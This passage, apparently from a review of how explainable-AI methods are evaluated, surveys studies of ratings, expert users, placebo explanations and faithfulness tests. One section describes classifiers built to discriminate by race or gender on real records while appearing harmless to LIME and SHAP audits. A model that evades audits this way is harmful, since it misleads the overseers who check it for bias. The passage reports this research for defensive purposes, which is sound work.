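The usual argument for ratings is that they cost less than tests of understanding, but the strength of that argument depends on who takes part. Colin and colleagues paid each online participant $1.40 and put the cost of testing one more method on one pair of categories at about $50, so cost is a poor reason to skip a test with lay people. The argument is stronger for cardiologists, because their time is much more expensive and a single rating takes only a few seconds.

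Ratings are also easier to repeat than comprehension tests. A hospital can ask its staff the same question every month, and can ask it of users of several tools. A comprehension test needs new questions for every model, and people who take it twice may remember the answers.

People's opinions can also reveal faults that a test score would not show. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians who treat heart disease praised SHAP's bars and colours but found the axis labels unclear. One said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A short explanation cleared up most of the confusion about the labels. Participants also asked for reference lines showing normal values.

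Ratings may help predict whether people will use a tool, since an explanation can't help clinicians who find it too unpleasant to read. In the blood-order experiment from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, clinicians' ratings correlated with their acceptance of the advice. But the link is not dependable. Rago and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care doctors in which how well the doctors said they understood the explanations was unrelated to how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

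## Experts doing the task the model was built for

An explanation is useful to a fraud analyst deciding whether to block a payment, or to a surgeon grading a tumour, if it improves that decision. This depends largely on appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation could help with both, by showing a doubtful expert that the model has detected something real or that it has responded to something irrelevant.

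### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model, a collection of decision trees, gives each payment a risk score, and analysts review the payments with uncertain scores. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (another method for tree-based models). Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

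The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments. They made several changes to bring it closer to the analysts' real work:

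- They kept the real fraud rate, 15%.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague.
- There were 500 payments in each condition, instead of 200 or 300.
- Two extra conditions used random or irrelevant explanations.
- The main measure was lost revenue rather than accuracy.

With the weights they chose for the retailer, the new measure is

regret = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate purchases + 3 × value of approved frauds) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

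A legitimate purchase counts as four times its value because the customer is likely to buy again. Blocking it costs 0.8 times its value on average, since many customers pay another way and stay. Approving a fraud costs more because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the money and may attract further fraud.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 purchases of $100 each, three of them fraudulent, and makes two mistakes. Accuracy is 90% whatever the mistakes are. But regret is 2.4% if the analyst blocked two honest customers and 8.8% if the analyst approved two frauds.

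| Information shown in the 2024 study | Accuracy | Regret | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |

No explanation significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, which also costs the retailer money. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful.

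### Which change reversed the conclusion

The two studies disagree less about explanations than the 2024 paper suggests. It says the 2021 study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant. The studies differ most clearly on the effect of the model's score, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2024.

Too much changed at once for the experiments to isolate one cause. But the 2021 paper reports how many frauds the analysts caught and how many legitimate payments they blocked, so a reader can recalculate its results for a 15% fraud rate. The last two columns below show the recalculated results, assuming the analysts' error rates would stay the same and all payments have equal value.

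| Information shown in the 2021 study | Published accuracy, half fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72% | 13.8% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79% | 11.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78% | 12.4% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80% | 11.7% |

In the balanced sample, the analysts did best without the model. If their error rates stayed the same at the real fraud rate, they would be most accurate with explanations, because with explanations they blocked fewer legitimate payments, which are most of the payments at that rate. SHAP, LIME and the data alone lead to about equal regret. Whether analysts should see the model's output at all can therefore depend on the fraud rate and the measure.

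In the 2024 study, the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03) but did not clearly reduce regret, because the analysts missed about as many frauds as before.

Neither choice explains why the explanations lost their lead over the score alone, since they keep that lead in every column of the recalculated table. The bigger change was in the analysts' performance with only the score, when they caught 25% of frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2024. Their 2021 accuracy with only the score was 51.0%, based on 200 payments, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 58%. The explanations may therefore have looked helpful partly because that accuracy was low by chance. Experience from the first study and the option to escalate may also have helped the analysts in 2024.

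### Neurosurgeons and heat maps

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours on MRI scans. For each of up to 25 scans, they gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again, then saw a heat map and gave a final answer.

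The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The prediction improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.002), but adding the heat map did not (p = 0.35). The model alone was right 88.0% of the time, so surgeons using it were about as accurate as the model alone.

The researchers made the heat maps with SmoothGrad, which did best of the 16 methods they had tested for faithfulness. They tested each method by deleting the regions it marked as important.

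In the published counts, the surgeon was wrong at first and the model was right in 94 of 759 readings. Surgeons switched to the right answer in 36 of these after seeing the prediction. In another 50 readings, the surgeon was right at first and the model was wrong, and surgeons switched to the wrong answer in eight. The surgeons' main problem was therefore relying on the model too little, since they kept 58 wrong answers that it would have corrected. Although many errors were left to correct, the heat maps led to only nine changes for the better and four for the worse.

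In interviews, the surgeons complained that the maps showed where the model had found something but not what it was. One asked why a map marked only part of the dead tissue in a tumour, and said that "a picture is never an explanation". Surgeons wanted a written explanation of how each medical feature, such as swelling or a second tumour, contributed to the grade. They also wanted to know why some maps highlighted areas outside the tumour. But they found the maps useful for spotting small second tumours they had overlooked.

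### Skin conditions: lay people and physicians

A larger pair of experiments, on skin conditions, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The preprint, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reports on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the model's prediction and confidence alone
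- the prediction with a GradCAM heat map
- the prediction with similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V

They also varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Everyone judged 12 images, each with and without the AI.

The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The model was right about ten of each person's images and wrong about two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

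| Display | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It had the best overall results because the model was usually right, but the overall differences between displays were not significant. The extra harm it did compared with the prediction alone was significant (p = 0.035). If these effects stayed constant, the written explanation would do better than the prediction alone only when the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

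Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the model was right, lay people did about 12 points better with low-quality text than with low-quality heat maps. Vague text was still persuasive, though this doesn't show that people prefer it to precise text. In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The text pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign, and a lay reader would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

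The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of various skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), the reverse of the order among lay people. But the 8-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), so the experiment does not show that physicians do better without explanations.

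The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch the AI's errors. Expertise may well protect physicians, but they started out right only one time in nine, so their accuracy couldn't fall much, while lay people started near 70%.

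Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images the model also got right. This supports the case for expertise, but a student who ignored the model and couldn't diagnose the images it got wrong would also count as deferential.

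### A direct measure of appropriate reliance

In the 2025 study *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Clinicians normally estimate age from measurements, so even these specialists had no training in judging it by eye. They each judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart.

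The model compares parts of a scan with parts of scans it learned from. Its explanations therefore showed participants the matching images with the relevant areas highlighted, and did not use SHAP or LIME. None of the participants had used heat maps for image analysis before.

| | Alone | With prediction | With explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
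| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The explanations raised confidence slightly but significantly (p = 0.014) and had no significant effect on error, trust or reliance. The effect on error varied widely between people, with six making smaller errors when given explanations and four making larger ones.

The researchers measure appropriate reliance by checking whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and then whether the clinician moved towards the model's estimate.

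| | Clinician moved towards the model | Clinician did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model was closer to the truth | appropriate reliance | under-reliance |
| Model was further from the truth | over-reliance | appropriate reliance |

This measure depends on whether the advice was good, unlike weight of advice, which researchers used for the 63 clinicians who ordered blood. But it doesn't account for how far the clinician's estimate moved, and it can count an improvement as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the clinician estimates 215 and the model estimates 200. The model's error is larger, so moving towards its estimate counts as over-reliance, even if the clinician settles on 209, only one day out.

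### Nurses with explained schedules

Experiments like these can't show whether people keep looking at explanations once a tool is part of their work. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, followed 156 nurses at a Taiwanese hospital for six months before and six months after it introduced AI-assisted shift schedules with SHAP explanations.

Eighty-two of these nurses (52.6%) opened an explanation at least once per scheduling cycle. Nurses who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.456). Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 after the hospital introduced the system.

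The explanations may have had little to do with that rise, because the new schedules were also fairer. The share of night shifts worked by novices, who made up 27% of the nurses, fell from 42% to 27%. No comparison group received the same schedules without SHAP. The correlation could mean that explanations made nurses more satisfied, or that satisfied nurses were more willing to explore the system.

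The study's outcomes did not include nurses' understanding of the SHAP charts. Testing this was particularly important because the charts explained only a model's predictions of each nurse's capacity for work. A separate program assigned shifts using those predictions, staffing rules and nurses' preferences, so a nurse could read the chart correctly and still not know why she was given a Saturday night shift.

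### What ratings would have predicted

None of these studies collected ratings of clarity alone, but all of them recorded opinions that a designer might have used to choose a display.

| Study | What people reported | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, 2021 | LIME helped least with speed | LIME was the slowest of the three explanations |
| Fraud, 2024 | more confidence with explanations | no significant change in accuracy or regret |
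| Brain tumours | heat maps matched their judgement moderately well, 6.1 out of 10 | no significant change in accuracy |
| Skin conditions, physicians | significantly more confidence only with heat maps and text | largest average gain with the prediction alone |
| Ultrasound | some found explanations helpful, others did not | those who found them helpful tended to improve |
| Nurse schedules | viewers of SHAP were more satisfied | understanding not tested |

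In the 2024 fraud study, neither analysts' confidence nor their ratings showed whether explanations improved their decisions. With explanations, the share of decisions they felt sure about rose by more than 10 points, but the decisions did not clearly improve. The analysts rated the information they received much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant, yet their regret was about the same as with real explanations.

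Answers to more specific questions matched performance better. In the 2021 study, the analysts agreed least with "The explanation helped me decide faster" when they saw LIME, and they did take longest to decide with it. Jesus and colleagues suggest that LIME was unpopular because its explanations varied so little. LIME listed the same input in about 90% of transactions.

Among the ultrasound participants, the correlation between finding explanations helpful and the change in error was −0.74. There were only ten participants, so the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.21, and the researchers also tested many other characteristics. Nothing they could have asked beforehand predicted who would benefit, so a hospital would have to let its staff try the explanations before their opinions became useful.

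The surgeons rated how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement, which is a measure of plausibility. Their ratings gave some indication of the model's mistakes, since two of the four lowest-rated maps came from wrong predictions. The model made a third mistake according to the official diagnosis, but Jin and colleagues doubt that diagnosis. For each of the two undisputed mistakes, 25 of 30 surgeons were right at first and 21 were still right after seeing the prediction. After they saw the heat map, the number rose to 23 in one case and fell to 20 in the other. Surgeons could see that these maps were poor, but this did not reliably lead them back to the right answer.

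### The cost of testing with experts

Jin and colleagues contacted 236 eligible people and enrolled 35, none of them radiologists. The fraud studies used all three analysts available for that retailer's work.

Because these studies have so few participants, researchers often show everyone the same conditions in the same order. The fraud analysts always saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations. In the 2024 study, SHAP was the first explanation shown and the irrelevant explanations were the last, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the analysts' slowness with SHAP. The surgeons had already answered twice before they saw a heat map, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

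Even a larger set of cases can give too little information. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 payments include only about 75 frauds, and regret depends heavily on those. The 2024 study's results are therefore consistent with explanations having a modest benefit or doing some harm.

Simulating the expert with an algorithm is cheaper. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) tested simulated users on the fraud task and found that TreeInterpreter and SHAP did better than LIME. The real analysts in 2024 also had the highest regret with LIME, but the differences between the three methods were not significant, so the human results neither confirm nor contradict the simulation. Simulations could help researchers choose which displays to test, but they can't show whether a person will read an explanation or ignore it.

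Each study also tested a particular interface. The fraud analysts saw a list of six inputs, but said in interviews that they wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions and wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant parts of the transaction. The surgeons wanted words with their heat maps. A display that met these requests might work better with the same underlying scores, but experts would have to test it on real cases to find out.

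## Experiments with false or empty explanations

An expert who rates an explanation sees the explanation, and perhaps the case, but not the calculation behind the prediction. The hypothetical sepsis warning from the first section listed textbook signs, although the model relied on whether a colleague had ordered a blood culture. Suppose a second hospital's model shows the same warning but does rely on those signs. A physician would have no basis for rating the two explanations differently, even though only the second is true.

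A more skilled physician or a larger panel would have the same problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, a 2022 paper, points out that people judge explanations using knowledge that is independent of the model, and concludes that measures of plausibility provide no useful information about how the model works. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because if most sepsis models rely on textbook signs, an explanation that lists those signs is more likely to be true than one that lists the patient's bed number. But a rating based on that expectation will be wrong for the unusual models that explanations are supposed to expose.

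Experts can catch some false explanations from the display alone. A chart might list a blood test that the patient never had, or SHAP scores might not add up to the prediction. A chart that is merely surprising, such as one in which a high fever lowers the risk of sepsis, is harder to judge. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites an argument by Gilpin and colleagues that an unreasonable explanation may be due to a fault in the model or in the explanation method. A physician would give the chart a low rating either way, but the hospital would need to retrain the model in the first case and replace the explanation method in the second. An engineer could tell which is at fault by changing the patient's temperature in the input and running the model again.

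### Random scores and empty sentences

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some people made-up scores as a placebo. They recruited 796 people online and showed them explanations of pairs of models that predict Airbnb listing prices. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to pick the more accurate model, which was always the New York one because the test listings were from New York.

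Each person saw one kind of explanation, and every kind used the same style of bar chart. The scores in the charts came from SHAP, a linear model (ridge or lasso), or a random-number generator. Half the groups saw models that used only numerical inputs, and the others saw models that also used categories.

| Correct choices | Numerical inputs only | With categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
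| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People shown SHAP scores were right 69.5% of the time, and the placebo group, who were shown random scores, were right 60.2% of the time. SHAP can therefore be credited with only about 9 of the almost 20 points by which its group beat guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random scores chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions told them not to. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with categories and five of the ten without, which is very close to the observed results.

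That experiment measured choices, but two others also collected ratings. Both used "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no new information. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant. The empty explanation of a move was "This move is the most advantageous", and the informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People who got informative explanations did better on later puzzles, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

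The same researchers repeated the comparison with a different task in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to start drawing a state pension. After practice with informative explanations, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. The two groups that received explanations were almost equally satisfied with the assistant.

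A more specific question may have worked better. People rated the informative explanations as more helpful for understanding the task, by 0.30 standard deviations. The difference was not significant, but with 63 people in each group, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of that size. People who made smaller errors also gave higher ratings, and they had seen their errors before filling in the questionnaire.

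The researchers had expected people to be more satisfied with even an empty explanation than with none. Ratings of the practice session in the pension experiment did not show this, so support for the common idea that any explanation raises satisfaction is mixed.

### Explanations that leave out race and gender

A misleading explanation, unlike an empty one, can give readers a reason to trust a bad model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied this in *How do I fool you?* with law students who knew something about bail decisions. The students first said which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most objected to its using race and gender.

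The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but not the two preferred inputs. They wrote the model as a list of if-then rules so that some students could read it directly. Others saw one of three simplified rule lists that nearly always gave the same answer as the model. All the students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Same answer as the model | Would deploy it |
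|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The 41 students in this stage were split into groups of about ten, so one or two people could account for the gap between 70% and 88%. The gap between either figure and 9.1% is much too large to explain that way. The students seem to have read the rules carefully, because nearly all of those who saw race and gender in the list rejected the model. The other two lists misled students by leaving race and gender out.

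A rule list can match a model's answers and still include the wrong inputs if the inputs are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a case in which two inputs always have the same value. If the model uses only the second input, a rule that uses only the first will still match it perfectly, so a high match rate does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful in the sense used here.

Six other students could question the system, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to measure the benefit, but the result fits the argument about access, because these students could look for what a fixed explanation had left out.

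### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) changed the model rather than the explanation software. Both methods rely on altered records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. The researchers exploited this by building models that decided by race or gender alone when given real records but behaved harmlessly when given altered ones. When they tested the models on data about criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants, the explanations generally pointed to harmless inputs.

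A rater who understood such a chart perfectly would still be wrong about the model. The experiment matters even though most developers don't intend to deceive anyone, because it shows that LIME and SHAP can depend heavily on how a model treats unrealistic records. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

### Heat maps of ruined networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps meant to explain a network depend on what it has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

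Simple gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using the network. In Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers. The positive and negative scores no longer matched those in the original map, but a person judging by eye could easily miss that.

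In a second check, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but could only guess the labels of new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the images. People in the study by Kares and colleagues gave about the same satisfaction ratings to Guided Backpropagation, which fails these checks, and GradCAM, which passes them.

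*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results depend on the images, so the failure may not hold for other images. If a picture contains one object, a good map may outline that object whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed this version of the test.

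### When methods disagree about one prediction

Ratings might still help people choose between conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They meant that the methods differed on which inputs ranked highest, the order of those inputs, or the direction in which they pushed the prediction. They did not count differences in the scores themselves, since 24 of the 25 considered the values incomparable across methods.

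The researchers turned these complaints into measures of how well two explanations agree. Suppose LIME's top three inputs for a defendant are, in order, earlier crimes, age and time in jail, while SHAP's are earlier crimes, time in jail and the current charge. The lists share two of three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only one input, earlier crimes, has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.33.

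The amount of disagreement varied with the data. For photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. For news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared conflicting explanations of a model that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input only 7.0%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows that the chosen explanation is faithful to this model. Of the 14 who said they ran into such conflicts in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two suggested calculating a measure such as faithfulness.

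*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would reduce some confusion for users, but agreement would not prove the explanations true, since Slack and colleagues built models for which both LIME and SHAP gave misleading explanations. When two methods disagree, both explanations can still be true, because each method defines an input's contribution differently.

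### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers usually test a circuit by checking whether it gives the same outputs as the whole model, but different circuits can pass that test. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example based on XOR, written ⊕. The XOR of several 0s and 1s is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

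- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = x₁ and v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six parts. Identical parts cancel each other, so the output always equals x₂. Three smaller circuits give the same result:

| x₁, x₂ | Whole network | v₁ alone | v₂ ⊕ v₄ | v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
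| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most readers would probably find v₁ clearest, because it just copies the second input. The circuit with v₂ and v₄ instead compares the inputs and then cancels out the first one. Neither fully explains the network. Setting v₁ to 0 in the full network makes the output always 0, and setting v₂, v₃, v₄ or v₅ to 0 also produces some wrong answers, while setting v₆ to 0 makes no difference.

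Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, because smaller circuits are generally easier to interpret. But a circuit's small size is not evidence that the model uses that circuit alone.

Researchers normally check a circuit on only a limited sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues also use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the model for every input within a region, such as every slightly altered version of an image. In their tests on image networks, tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling stop matching the model. A proof over a whole region is much stronger evidence than a sample that a circuit reproduces a behaviour. Researchers can't use it to choose between the three circuits in the table, though, because each of them matches the network on every possible input.

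*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their experimental methods differed. An outside expert could not have discovered this by rating the two accounts for clarity.

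Lan and colleagues also summarise proposals from 2025 for statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. Shi and colleagues point out that a large effect in activation patching is not enough, and researchers must also check whether each part of a circuit is necessary. This check is useful, but a circuit can pass it and still contain parts it doesn't need. The circuit with v₁, v₂ and v₃ passes because removing any one part breaks it, yet v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other and could both be removed.

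### Is agreement with experts a goal?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should get credit for matching expert opinion. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue against using this match, called plausibility, as a criterion. Researchers usually measure plausibility by checking whether a heat map covers the region a person would mark, or whether an explanation's scores correlate with human ones. These measures are most dangerous when developers use them to choose or improve a method. In the invented sepsis case, the text generator would score higher than a faithful method because physicians agree with its sentences. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations may deceive users and spread false knowledge.

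Defenders of plausibility as a criterion reply that people need it to make sense of an explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, and intelligibility as a prerequisite for usefulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility as a criterion because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. But people can understand an explanation they find absurd. For example, readers of the LIME chart that attributed a religious classification to message headers understood it well enough to see that the model was faulty.

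*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) defends a more careful version of the criterion, one that accounts for the reader's expertise and allows for several valid explanations instead of comparing every explanation with one human answer. This version would be fairer to unusual explanations, but it would still measure agreement with people.

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, make "expert alignment" a goal separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. Their benchmark tests explanations written by language models for seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. Ten specialists helped list what an expert would consider in each task. For sepsis, one criterion is that being over 65 increases the risk.

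A language model, GPT-5-mini, splits each explanation into separate claims, discards irrelevant or unsupported ones, and compares the rest with the experts' criteria. A claim scores 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match, and 0 for no match or if it was discarded. For example, "The patient is at risk as they are 72 years old" scores 1, while the same claim about a 64-year-old may score 0.5. The explanation's score is the average across all its claims, so an explanation with those two claims and two irrelevant ones would score (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

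This goal makes sense when a doctor uses the explanation to make a decision. She can check that the patient is 72 and judge whether age matters, even if the language model reached its answer in some other way. Havaldar and colleagues also describe a high score as a sign that the model "thinks like an expert", but the score only measures whether the text resembles an expert's reasoning. The false sepsis explanation would probably score close to 1, because an expert would mention the same signs.

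I think it is reasonable to want a model to reason as experts do, but an explanation that matches expert reasoning is evidence that the model does so only if the explanation is faithful. Researchers therefore need to test faithfulness first.

### How to add false explanations to a rating study

Researchers can mix false explanations with real ones, in the same format, without telling raters which are which. They can use different kinds of false explanation to answer different questions.

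| Planted explanation | How to make it | What equally high ratings would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | restate the prediction in other words | raters reward having an explanation at all |
| Random | shuffle the scores among the inputs | raters pay little attention to the content |
| Plausible but false | give the highest score to a textbook sign that the model ignores | raters can't detect a false but sensible explanation |

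Suppose 12 cardiologists give real SHAP charts an average of 4.2 for clarity and shuffled ones 4.0. The comparison shows that they would have given most of that 4.2 to any chart in the same format, so reporting the 4.2 alone would overstate their approval of the real charts. The similar scores may be acceptable for clarity, since a false chart can be easy to read, but they would be alarming if the question were whether the chart shows how the model works.

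Random explanations are not a sufficient control, because many of them look odd. The fraud analysts' low ratings of such explanations show that they noticed something was wrong, but they might still have missed a false explanation that looked sensible. Even vague text persuaded lay readers in the dermatology experiment.

Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. That is fair for studies meant to show that a method is useful, since being more helpful than a false explanation is a low standard. But false explanations are necessary for finding out what the ratings measure. Researchers should use past cases, so that no patient is affected, and tell participants afterwards which explanations were false.

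Researchers should run faithfulness tests before these experiments, because the tests need no raters and can save experts from judging explanations already known to be wrong. For SHAP or LIME, researchers can train a copy of the model to rely on one known input and check that the explanation includes that input. For heat maps, they can randomise the network's weights. For circuits, Lan and colleagues recommend running the method on random models or scrambled labels, trying new inputs, and intervening in the model. Tests that alter inputs should use realistic records wherever possible.
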